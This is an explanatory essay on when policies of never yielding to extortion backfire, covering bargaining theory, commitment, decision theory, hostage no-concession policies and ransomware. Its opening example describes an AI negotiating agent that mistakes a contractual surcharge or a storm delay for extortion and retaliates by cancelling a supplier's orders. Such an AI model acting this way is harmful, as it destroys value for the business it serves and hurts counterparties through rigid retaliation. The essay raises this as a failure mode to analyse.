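# When Policies of Never Giving In to Extortion Backfire

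## Threats, commitments and the policy of never giving in

An agent with a policy of never giving in to extortion commits in advance to refuse an extortionist's demands, whatever the threat, and to retaliate if the extortionist carries it out. Governments and individuals have long held versions of this policy, and a software agent negotiating for someone can follow it more rigidly than most people could. The theory behind the policy comes mostly from the economics of bargaining.

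Suppose a furniture chain lets an AI agent handle its dealings with suppliers. A lamp maker threatens to withhold the December shipment unless the agent pays an extra $40,000 by Friday. Without the lamps, the chain would lose far more than $40,000, and the lamp maker would lose a sale. The agent has instructions to refuse such demands and, if the supplier withholds the shipment, to cancel every other order with that supplier, even at a loss. If the lamp maker is only testing whether the agent will pay and knows about these instructions, it will probably drop the demand.

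The same firmness can go wrong in three ways. First, the $40,000 may be a surcharge that the contract allows, and another buyer may be ready to pay it. The lamp maker then sells the shipment elsewhere, and the chain has no lamps because its agent mistook a price dispute for extortion. Second, the lamp maker may back down and ship the lamps, but a storm closes the port. When no lamps arrive on Friday, the agent concludes that the lamp maker has carried out its threat and cancels the other orders. Third, the lamp maker may also use a negotiating agent instructed never to back down, and nobody can change those instructions before Friday. Both sides then lose the sale, though each would have preferred almost any compromise.

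### Threats, extortion and ordinary disputes

A threat is an announcement that one will harm another unless the other meets a demand, even though carrying out the harm would leave the threatener worse off. This makes threats puzzling. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that many so-called threats only describe what the speaker would want to do anyway, such as a firm's warning that it will cut its price if its competitor does. By contrast, a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour has no incentive to strike, either before the event or after. It makes the threat because doing so may be enough to win the few cents.

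Extortion is a demand backed by a threat that the threatener would have no reason to carry out except to gain leverage. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. She gains nothing from Bob's ruin, so she would not press the button if she had no hope of getting money from him.

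In an ordinary dispute, the two sides have conflicting claims, and each side's fallback (suing, leaving, repossessing) serves its own interest whether or not it changes what the other side does. A reader's comment on Samin's online essay *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives the example of a mortgage. "Pay or we'll repossess your house" is worded like a threat, but the bank is better off repossessing than letting a defaulter stay, so a borrower who refuses on principle loses the house. The lamp maker with another buyer is in the same position as the bank.

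Extortion is harder to distinguish from ordinary bargaining than the definitions suggest. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the payoffs in extortion have the same structure as those in bargaining over a trade. In both, two parties haggle over how much one will pay to avoid an outcome that is worse for both. The difference lies in the default, which is roughly what each party would have done if it were just pursuing its own interest, though the essay acknowledges that this notion is vague. For example, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion against an egoist whose default is to walk past, yet most people support such laws.

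Wording alone doesn't show whether a statement is a threat either. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, a philosophical account of threatening speech, imagines a group choosing a film. The one person who has been outvoted says "I'm going home." This could be a threat to spoil the evening, or the speaker may have just remembered leaving the oven on. A single negotiation can also combine ordinary bargaining with punitive threats. In Schelling's example, two countries are negotiating their tariffs on cheese and cars, an ordinary dispute until one threatens to change some other tariff purely to punish the other.

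### The ultimatum game and Chicken

Theorists study these situations with two small games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum such as $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, both get nothing.

| Offer to the responder | Responder accepts (proposer, responder) | Responder rejects (proposer, responder) |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5, $5 | $0, $0 |
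| $4 | $6, $4 | $0, $0 |
| $1 | $9, $1 | $0, $0 |

In experiments, proposers tend to offer more than the minimum, and responders turn some offers down. A responder who cared only about money would take the $1, since the alternative is nothing, and a proposer who foresaw this would have no reason to offer more. In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982), people played for 4 or 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37 percent of the sum, and 7 of 21 proposers offered an equal split. With experienced players a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, and responders rejected 5 of 21 offers.

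Someone who turns down $4 out of $10 is applying a fairness standard, a rule for deciding which division is fair and which demand is excessive. If a responder always rejects less than $5, any proposer who knows this has a good reason to offer $5. If the proposer doesn't know it, or has a different fairness standard, the two reach an impasse and lose what an agreement would have brought them, here the whole $10.

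Chicken has two drivers heading straight at each other. Each can swerve or go straight. With the payoffs that Samin uses, and driver A's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| A goes straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

Each driver does best to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight, losing 1 instead of 100. Each driver's choice therefore depends on what they expect the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that B swerves. Going straight then earns A an average of 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), while swerving earns −(1 − *p*). Going straight is better only if *p* is above 99/104, or about 95 percent. A driver who can convince the other that they will go straight wins, because the other then does better by swerving.

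*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay on conflict between advanced AI systems, treats these two games as the prototypes of a bargaining problem. The parties agree that some deal would be better than none, but they want different deals. This makes bargaining harder than coordinating on an outcome everyone already agrees on.

### How giving up options can help

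Schelling argued that a bargainer can make the other side expect firmness by giving up some of his own options. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. If the buyer just says he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would still gain $2,000 by paying $18,000. Suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $18,000 would then leave him $3,000 worse off than not buying. He can now prove that he won't pay more than $16,000, so the seller must either accept that price or keep the house.

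A step of this kind is a commitment because it binds an agent's future choice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, counts an agent as bound if going back is impossible or carries a significant penalty. A commitment works mainly by being credible, which means that others have reason to believe it binds. Schelling noted that a buyer whose commitment the seller can't see gives up flexibility for nothing. The seller may also have already committed to $19,000, or may pay the third party a modest sum to call off the bet.

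Bets are an artificial device, but there are more common ones. A buyer can send an agent authorized to pay no more than $16,000 when the board that set the limit can't meet again for months. A union can stir up its members until its negotiators would lose their positions if they settled for less. In Chicken, a driver can speed up until he can't stop. Each of these tactics leaves the other side with what Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage. He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, and that he saw it used continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

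Commitments can also be conditional, and a threat requires a conditional commitment. In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) describe a game in which ordinary play leaves each player with 2. Suppose one player commits in advance to a reply that leaves both with 0 if the other makes the usual move. The other then does better to switch and accept 1, which gives the committed player 3 without the threat being carried out. They add that a software agent is committed in much the same way if nobody can reprogram it during the negotiation, since everyone then knows it will follow its program. Both sides can use this tactic, and if each commits without the other knowing, both can end up with the worst outcome.

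### The two rules in the blanket policy

According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, threats are pointless against a population of agents "who never give in and are quick to punish extortionists." Such agents follow two rules. The never-yield rule is to refuse every demand the agent classes as extortion. The retaliation rule is to respond to every carried-out threat by harming the extortionist, whatever the consequences. The blanket policy combines both rules.

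An agent can have a rule of never giving in without a rule of punishing extortionists, or the reverse. The essay's example of a public refusal to give in is the United States' stated policy on ransom demands from terrorists, which a government could follow without ever retaliating against kidnappers. An agent could also give in and punish the extortionist later, or punish someone just for making a threat.

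The two rules also cost different things, which is easiest to see with Alice and Bob. Suppose that Bob has a button too. It destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000. Compared with a world in which Alice never made her demand, the possible outcomes are these:

| After Alice demands $1,000 | Change for Alice | Change for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice does nothing | $0 | $0 |
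| Bob refuses, Alice presses her button | −$500 | −$10,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses, Bob presses his | −$2,500 | −$11,000 |

(Bob has only $10,000, so the last figure takes it that he can go into debt.)

The never-yield rule removes the first row, the settlement that would have cost Bob $1,000. If Alice presses her button anyway, he is $9,000 worse off than if he had paid. The retaliation rule applies only after she has pressed it, and it adds a fight that costs Alice another $2,000 and Bob another $1,000 without recovering any of his losses. The argument for the rule is that knowing about it beforehand could deter Alice, since pressing the button would cost her $2,500 instead of $500.

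So the rules need to be assessed separately. If Alice gives up as soon as she learns that Bob never pays, that would support the never-yield rule but leave open whether Bob's button adds anything. Mistakes also have different consequences under each rule. An agent that wrongly refuses loses a deal it may be able to reopen, while one that wrongly retaliates harms someone who may also have a retaliation rule.

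The retaliation rule is itself a threat on the definition above, because it announces a harm that the retaliator would be worse off for inflicting. Others may not see it as defensive. *Factors of extortion scenarios* warns that preparing strong counterthreats may be indistinguishable from preparing to threaten. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005), credited Schelling with showing that being able to hit back can be worth more than being able to withstand an attack, and that a threat of retaliation is easier to believe and works better when the response is not certain to follow. The second finding may be a reason to make the response less automatic than it is under the retaliation rule, under which retaliation is certain.

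### What bounded agents get wrong

Alice and Bob can both read the table, but a bounded agent has limited information, computing power and foresight, so it makes errors about others. Every person, government and AI system is bounded, though some much more than others. Four kinds of error matter for the blanket policy.

An agent can mistake an ordinary claim, an accident or a harmless act for extortion or an attack. Such a mistake is a false positive. For example, the furniture chain's agent saw that the lamps hadn't arrived and inferred that the supplier had held them back, when the cause was a storm.

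An agent that never gives in to extortion can be wrong about what kind of demand it faces, as with the contractual surcharge. It can mistake a legitimate demand for a threat, or a threat for a legitimate demand. Schiller observes that people often leave part of a threat unsaid so that they can deny it later, so an agent looking for explicit threats will miss real ones.

Errors about the other side's payoffs are harder to avoid, because the other side often has a reason to cause them. Whether the lamp maker's message is extortion depends on how much the lamp maker would lose by holding back the shipment, and only the lamp maker knows that. Schelling noted that threateners may pretend they would lose little by carrying out the threat, or feign a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the loss. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* similarly notes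 that one side in a fight may suspect the other of bluffing about its chances of winning and have no objective way to check.

Finally, an agent can misjudge the other side's commitments. Both parties gain from looking immovable whether or not they are, so a declaration of firmness is weak evidence unless it would be hard to fake. A small misjudgment can cause a large loss. With the Chicken payoffs above, a driver who puts the chance of the other swerving at 97 percent should go straight, and one who puts it at 90 percent should swerve. If the other driver can no longer turn, the first driver loses 100 and the second loses 1. More careful observation would help, but *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that bargainers have a motive to commit before they have observed much, because an agent that waits to learn the other's demand loses the chance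 to influence it.

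## When refusing to pay deters extortion

Suppose for now that nobody makes any of these errors. Alice knows how Bob will respond to a threat, and both know what every outcome is worth to the other. A policy of refusing then works very well. The usual way to show this is backward induction, which means working out what the last player in a game will do, then what the player before them will do knowing that, and so on back to the first move.

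### Solving the threat game from the end

If Alice threatens to wipe out Bob's $10,000 unless he pays her $1,000, and he refuses, she has to decide whether to carry out the threat. Doing so would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so she doesn't. Bob expects this and refuses, and Alice expects him to refuse, so she has no reason to make the demand. Bob doesn't need a policy of refusing in this case because the threat isn't credible.

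To get any money, Alice has to make it likely that she would press the button at a loss. Cartwright, Hernandez Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, show how much an extortionist depends on this. They adapted a model of kidnapping by the economist Reinhard Selten to ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can sell back the key. The criminal names a ransom, and the victim can offer less. The lower the offer, the likelier the criminal is to destroy the files in a fit of irrational aggression, and this probability reaches *a* if the victim offers nothing. If the files are worth *W* to the victim, and the police catch the criminal and recover the ransom with probability *q*, the most profitable demand is

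*D* = [*a* / (1 + *a*)] × [*W* / (1 − *q*)]

If the files are worth $10,000 and there is no chance of arrest, the criminal should demand $3,333 when *a* is 0.5, $909 when it is 0.1, and nothing when it is zero. When *a* is zero, the criminal always acts sensibly and would rather take a small sum than none, so victims have no reason to offer him much.

So suppose Alice binds herself to press the button if Bob refuses to pay. She first chooses whether to threaten him, and he then chooses whether to pay. If Bob decides only after the threat arrives, he pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $10,000. Alice foresees this and threatens him. But if she knows that Bob follows the never-yield rule, she leaves him alone, because threatening him would cost her $500. Bob keeps all his money and never has to act on his rule.

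Alice doesn't have to be certain Bob will refuse to be deterred. If she puts the probability at *r*, her expected gain from a threat is 1,000(1 − *r*) − 500*r* dollars, which is positive only if *r* is below two thirds. If she also expects Bob to retaliate with his own button, a refusal costs her $2,500, and the threat is worth making only if *r* is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. The retaliation rule can therefore make up for some doubt about the never-yield rule, as long as Alice believes Bob would retaliate.

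### Choosing the policy before the threat arrives

If Alice threatened Bob despite his rule against paying, he would be better off giving in than refusing, so he would have a reason to break the rule. He could bind himself to it in one of the ways that Schelling described, but some decision theorists think a rational agent can keep to such a rule without these devices.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend functional decision theory, which Schwarz contrasts with the more popular causal decision theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A causal decision theorist compares what each available act would bring about, while a functional decision theorist considers what would happen if the theory itself recommended each act. If the theory recommended paying blackmailers, a blackmailer who can predict its followers would have a reason to threaten them. If it recommended refusing, she mostly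 wouldn't bother, so a follower of the theory refuses. Updateless decision theory also leads to refusal, because the agent picks the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, and then follows it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that such an agent might ignore any evidence that a threat is credible. The agent might also refrain from extortion, reasoning that it could just as easily have been the target.

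Whether Bob does better by refusing depends on how accurately Alice predicts his policy. Suppose she predicts it correctly with probability *c*, threatens him only if she expects him to pay, and always presses the button if he refuses. A policy of paying then costs Bob 1,000*c* dollars on average, and a policy of refusing costs him 10,000(1 − *c*) dollars. Refusing is better if *c* is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, a payer loses $990 on average and a refuser loses $100. At 80 percent, a payer loses $800 and a refuser loses $2,000.

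Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, thinks their advice is insane. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face a similar situation again. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but fallible predictor. Schwarz writes that of course this person should pay, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. Causal decision theorists do better once they are being blackmailed, but functional decision theorists are blackmailed less often.

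The policy calculation doesn't always favor refusing, so the example is less of a problem for refusers than it looks. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1 million, then by the sums above, refusing a $1 demand is the better policy only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one error in a million. A never-yield rule does worst when a small demand is backed by a threat of enormous harm, even for someone who accepts that we should evaluate policies.

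Schwarz offers another way to design an agent that refuses, which is to give it a sense of pride so that it would rather ruin itself along with the blackmailer than submit. Causal decision theory then recommends refusing, because that is what the agent prefers. This makes the philosophical dispute less pressing for someone building an agent, since both designs refuse and both deter threats only if threateners know they will refuse. If Alice can't tell a proud Bob from a meek one, his pride won't deter her. Even perfect prediction may not protect Bob, because Alice could try to commit herself first.

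### Four assumptions in the argument

The argument depends on four assumptions about Alice. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest of the example the same, including Bob's refusal to pay.

| Assumption | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice predicts Bob's policy | She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he'll pay | She expects to gain $250 by threatening, so she threatens and then presses the button |
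| Alice responds to incentives | She is furious with Bob and ignores the cost | She threatens and presses, although she knows he won't pay |
| Alice loses by carrying out the threat | A rival of Bob's will give her $700 if she ruins him | Pressing earns her $200, so his refusal doesn't stop her |
| Bob can tell Alice from other people | The demand comes from a lender whom Bob owes $1,000, and who profits by seizing his property | Bob refuses to pay a debt and loses the property |

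In the first three cases Bob loses $10,000, where a payer would usually have lost $1,000. If refusing costs nothing when it deters and $10,000 when it doesn't, it beats paying only if it deters more than nine in ten of the people who would have threatened a payer. Retaliation raises the cost of each failure to $11,000, so adding it makes sense only if it prevents more than one in eleven of the attacks that refusal alone would not.

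The fourth case is different because the lender has done nothing wrong. To avoid it, Bob needs a definition of extortion that he can apply to the demands he receives.

### Lapan and Sandler on the pledge never to negotiate

Governments have made the same argument about hostages for decades. If a country never makes concessions, kidnappers have nothing to gain by taking its citizens. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) examines when a government would want to bind itself to such a policy.

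*Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes the model. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines the chance that an attempt to take hostages fails. The terrorists weigh that chance and the chance that the government will concede, and attack if they expect to gain. The game can end in four ways: the terrorists don't attack, they attack and fail, they take hostages and get what they demanded, or they take hostages and get no concessions.

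Let θ be the probability that an attack fails and *p* the probability that the government concedes once the terrorists have hostages. Let *F*, *C* and *N* be what the terrorists gain from a failed attack, a concession and a refusal. They attack if

θ*F* + (1 − θ)[*pC* + (1 − *p*)*N*] > 0

A pledge that the terrorists fully believe makes *p* zero. Suppose half of all attacks fail, a failure is worth −2 to the group, and holding hostages without getting a concession is worth −1. The group then expects −1.5 from an attack and does not attack. If publicity from the hostage crisis raises the −1 to 3, the group expects 0.5 and attacks even though it fully believes the pledge. Sandler and Arce make this point about fanatical groups, which may gain from advertising their cause or from martyrdom without winning a concession.

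A government may also break its pledge in the first really painful case, because it makes the pledge without knowing who the hostages will be. Suppose it rates the harm from conceding at 10 whoever the hostages are, and the harm from refusing at 4 for most hostages but 30 for a classroom of children. It will then refuse to concede for most hostages but give in for the children. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the plan that was best in advance is no longer best when the government has to act. Terrorists who understand this have a reason to look for the hostages a government can least bear to lose. Sandler and Arce give two examples from countries with strict policies. In 1974, Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized in Maalot, and in 1985–86 the Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in Lebanon.

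Lapan and Sandler concluded that a no-negotiation policy is fully effective only if the pledge is credible, the government knows in advance what it will lose by refusing, the terrorists gain only from concessions, and protection is good enough to prevent any successful hostage-taking. A government with protection that good would hardly need the pledge. Sandler and Arce call all four assumptions suspect in practice. They suggest that stopping a government from breaking its pledge would take something like a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for conceding.

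Governments have continued to break such pledges. Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024), in *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*, note that Germany, France and Italy paid millions in ransoms shortly after the G8 countries committed in 2013 not to pay terrorist groups. They also surveyed 301 Americans, whose average agreement that the government should never concede was 5 out of 7. In a later study, people favored concessions more after reading about the benefits. A long and widely reported captivity probably affects voters similarly, which may be one reason elected governments find the pledge hard to keep.

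### Kidnappings and national policies

In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested whether concessions lead to more kidnappings, using records from 1978 to 2013. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly make concessions, most of which are also in the EU. They used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, in which the number of kidnappings in each period varies randomly around an underlying rate, to estimate when that rate shifted and how much the kidnappers' earlier successes raised it.

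They found that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole period. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016) quotes Sandler's summary that each person a government gets back by giving in leads to approximately one more kidnapping.

Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation, reports how often the kidnappers in these data obtained concessions:

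| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly concede | 20.2% | 23.8% |

None of these rates is zero, so the study compares countries whose hostages brought concessions about a tenth of the time with countries where this happened about a fifth or a quarter of the time. This is reasonable evidence about making fewer concessions, but much weaker evidence about never making any, as the never-yield rule requires. Other governments may also have made some of the concessions for American hostages.

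Jenkins doubts that the American policy deters anyone. In the database he used, kidnappers took 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, more than any other nationality he lists, followed by 149 British, 143 French and 108 German victims. So the two countries with the clearest policies against concessions had the most victims. The number of Americans taken also did not fall steadily after the United States adopted its policy in 1973. It was 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s. Jenkins warns that it is hard to conclude much from an average of only eight a year. But a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton also found little sign that jihadist groups chose their victims by nationality, and New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, which covers 1,185 Western hostages, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number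 of its citizens kidnapped.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Counts of victims by nationality don't adjust for how many Americans live and travel in dangerous places, or for how much a group hates the United States. Sandler told Horner that Americans would be the main target whatever their government did, and that concessions would have made things worse. He could be right about concessions even if Americans are still targeted most often.

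Brandt and colleagues estimated that concessions raised the median rate of kidnappings by 80 percent for the EU after 2006 and by 72 percent for the ten conceding countries after 2008. These estimates depend on whether they separated the effect of concessions from everything else that changed. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were then active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. Kidnappers there may have taken whichever foreigners they came across, without knowing their nationality beforehand. If so, ransoms were not the main reason more Europeans became hostages. Settling this would require data on how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach, but Jenkins found that existing databases lacked much simpler details.

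Jenkins's reasons for doubting deterrence match the assumptions in the Alice and Bob example quite closely. Kidnappers may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may not care. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings and probably didn't know the American policy. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118. Jenkins thinks most of these were criminal gangs, who didn't care whether the government or someone else paid the ransom. The United States has never stopped families and companies from paying, so a gang could believe the government's pledge and still expect money.

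In Argentina in the 1970s, the government's refusal to give in seems to have led guerrillas to kidnap corporate executives instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Brazil's government gave in, freeing 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused, but its guerrillas went on kidnapping people, often for publicity. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries, and Jenkins gives most of the credit to the often brutal suppression of the groups responsible. He thinks there is better evidence that paying encourages kidnappers than that refusing deters them, though he admits to being "on soft ground."

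He also notes that kidnapping is uncommon in the United States, even though families there have routinely paid ransoms, because the police usually catch the kidnappers. A high chance of prison deters kidnappers even when they are sure the family will pay.

Refusing to pay also endangers people already in captivity. In the West Point data, jihadist groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 32 percent of their British ones, compared with 12 percent of all non-American Western hostages. New America found that 43 percent of American hostages had died, were still captive or were unaccounted for, compared with 19 percent of all Western hostages. Jenkins attributes much of the difference to jihadists' hatred of the United States. But Loertscher and Milton observe that jihadists see France similarly, and French hostages were much more likely to go free.

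These figures make Sandler's one-for-one estimate harder to interpret. A concession that frees one hostage and causes one more kidnapping may or may not be a mistake, depending on what happens to the second hostage and what the kidnappers do with the money. Jenkins suggests measuring a ransom by the number of AK-47s it would buy. Brandt and colleagues' results support conceding less often if the aim is to reduce kidnappings, but those results alone can't show that a strict rule against concessions saves lives.

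### Ransomware

Ransomware criminals mostly want money and make far more demands than kidnappers do, which are both reasons to expect refusal to work better against them. But they can carry out their threat with almost no money or effort. Alice has to spend $500 to hurt Bob, while a criminal who has already encrypted someone's files only has to leave them that way. In Cartwright and colleagues' model, returning the files takes effort, because victims need technical help to decrypt them. A refusal therefore hurts the criminals only by wasting what they put into the attack.

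A fall in the share of victims who pay doesn't necessarily lead to fewer attacks. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 and the ransom is $100,000. Attacking is profitable as long as more than 5 percent of victims pay. If the share fell from 50 percent to 25 percent, the criminals' average income per attack would drop from $50,000 to $25,000, but they would still make an average profit of $20,000 per attack.

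Totals for ransom payments don't separate these effects either. *Showing the Receipts* (2024), a study of the ransomware business, cites reported payments of $220 million in 2019 and more than $1 billion in 2023. Each total is the number of attacks multiplied by the share of victims who pay and by the average payment. The total can rise even as the share who pay falls, if criminals attack more often or pick richer victims. The share is hard to measure, partly because victims and investigators often don't disclose the addresses that received payments. For CryptoLocker, an early ransomware strain, Cartwright and colleagues found estimates ranging from 2 to 40 percent.

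A single victim's refusal may also not help that victim. Suppose 30 percent of victims value their files at $10,000 and the rest at $1,000, and the criminal can't tell them apart. In the model, he earns the most by setting a ransom that only the first group will pay. The rest refuse and lose their files, and he keeps attacking anyway, because he allowed for their refusals when he set the ransom. But a criminal who targets a particular organization can look through its files, and perhaps its record of past payments, before setting a ransom. Such criminals are more likely to leave an organization alone if it has a reputation for refusing.

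Because the benefits of refusing go largely to other potential victims, Cartwright and colleagues argue that governments or another outside party must step in. One option is a legal ban on paying. If victims obeyed it and criminals knew that they did, criminals would mostly leave them alone. But Italy and Colombia outlawed kidnapping ransoms for a time, with little apparent effect according to Jenkins, who warns that such laws may drive negotiations underground and make criminals of families trying to save a relative. A ransomware ban could likewise lead victims to pay in secret. Reported payments would then fall even if nothing else changed, so the number of attacks would be a better test of whether the ban was working.

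Backups have an advantage over both bans and private refusals. A victim who can restore everything from a recent copy loses almost nothing by refusing, so *W* in the ransom formula is close to zero, and the most profitable demand is almost zero too. The criminal may not know about the backups and may attack anyway, but this victim, unlike Bob, loses little when deterrence fails.

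## Ordinary disputes mistaken for extortion

Bob lost his property because he applied a rule against extortion to an ordinary debt and refused to pay the lender. Anyone who adopts such a rule needs a classifier, or a way to tell extortion from other demands, which could be a written definition, a trained model or a person's gut feeling.

Extortion and trade have the same structure, so the form of a demand does little to distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber in an alley or from a company selling a life-saving drug. An agent that refused every demand with an unpleasant alternative would also refuse to pay ordinary bills, such as for electricity.

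Consider four demands:

- A bank tells a borrower who has missed several payments to pay or lose the house.
- A union whose contract has expired says its members will strike unless they get a raise.
- A woman injured by a faulty heater offers to settle with the manufacturer for $6,000, and says she will otherwise sue.
- A stranger demands $5,000 from a married man to keep quiet about his affair.

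Most people would probably call only the last one extortion. Philosophers and legal scholars have looked for a rule to sort such cases, mostly to decide when a threat voids a contract or excuses what someone did under pressure. They disagree about what the rule should compare, and their tests give different results even for these four demands.

### Worse off than what?

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay, which shaped most later work on coercion, distinguishes threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events." A proposal is a threat if it would leave its target worse off than this baseline. Banks normally repossess houses when borrowers stop paying, so the bank's letter isn't a threat by this test. The stranger's letter is a threat because the married man had no reason to expect exposure.

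But "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the target prefers, which here is a morning without a beating.

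Letting the target's preferences set the baseline works for the slave, but it is risky for an agent looking after its own interests. The philosopher Michael Gorr wanted to use this rule in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that workers would prefer to be paid for nothing and customers would prefer free electricity, so firing a shirker or cutting off a customer who doesn't pay would count as coercion. An agent that chose its own baselines could call almost any demand extortion.

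Comparing a proposal with what the recipient expected isn't enough to identify a threat either. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant is only making them a poorer offer. The heater manufacturer expected no lawsuit, so by this test any injured customer who writes to it is making a threat.

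Online debates about blackmail and trade have both run into disagreement over what counts as the "default." *extortion and trade negotiations* defines a demand as extortion if the victim would prefer the default both to giving in and to suffering the harm, and the extortionist would prefer the default to carrying out the harm. When the parties disagree about the default, these conditions become unclear, and each side can sincerely see the other as the extortionist. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans' default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union's was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Similarly, when a firm in a declining industry wants to cut pay, the union's default is the company's long-standing policy of decent pay, while management's is a profitable company.

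### Would the harm happen anyway?

Another approach is to ask what the threatener would have done if it had been unable to make the threat. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposed this test for contract law. A threat is contrived if the harm would not have happened without it, and otherwise it is only a warning. Banning contrived threats prevents harm, but banning warnings would hurt both sides. For example, a bank that couldn't warn a borrower before repossessing a house would repossess it anyway.

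The test suits the never-yield rule quite well, because refusing can only deter harm that depends on the prospect of payment.

Whether the threat to sue is contrived depends on how strong the claim is. Suppose a trial would cost the injured woman $4,000, and she would receive $12,000 if she won. With an 80 percent chance of winning, she can expect to gain $5,600, so she would sue even if she couldn't propose a settlement. With a 20 percent chance, she can expect to lose $1,600, so her threat is contrived. But if the manufacturer would also spend $4,000 on a trial, fighting even the weak claim would cost it $6,400 on average, more than the $6,000 she is asking for. So she may get her settlement either way, and the manufacturer can't tell from her letter which kind of claim she has.

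A threat can be contrived even if the threatener will carry it out. Elhauge describes a supplier who withholds deliveries one day at a time. Each day of delay hurts the customer, so the supplier has reason to hold out for another day in the hope that the customer will give in. The threat is credible, but it is contrived because the supplier would have delivered on time if it had no way to demand more money. An agent therefore can't conclude that a dispute is ordinary just because the other side's threat is credible.

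Usually no one can observe what would have happened without a threat, but in at least one case it became fairly clear. The US Congress threatened to withdraw existing funding for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, from states that refused to expand the program. The Supreme Court struck down this threat in 2012. As Elhauge noted in 2016, Congress then made no move to eliminate Medicaid, so it had evidently preferred the old program to none. This evidence emerged only after the threat was struck down, so an agent that has to answer a demand within days can't rely on getting similar evidence in time.

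The test also fails when two parties are each other's best partners. Suppose a shop's premises are worth $3,000 a month to the tenant, and nobody else would pay more than $2,000. At any rent in between, the landlord would have accepted less and the tenant would have paid more if each had been unable to hold out for better terms, so both have made contrived threats. Elhauge accepts that the test doesn't help here and that courts should enforce the deal. But two agents that followed the never-yield rule and used this test would each class the other as an extortionist and lose a deal worth $1,000 a month.

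Most strikes have the same structure. Workers lose wages by striking and wouldn't strike if they couldn't influence their employer, but the employer would often pay more if it couldn't refuse. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* distinguishes such threats to block a deal from extortion, but the difference again depends on the default.

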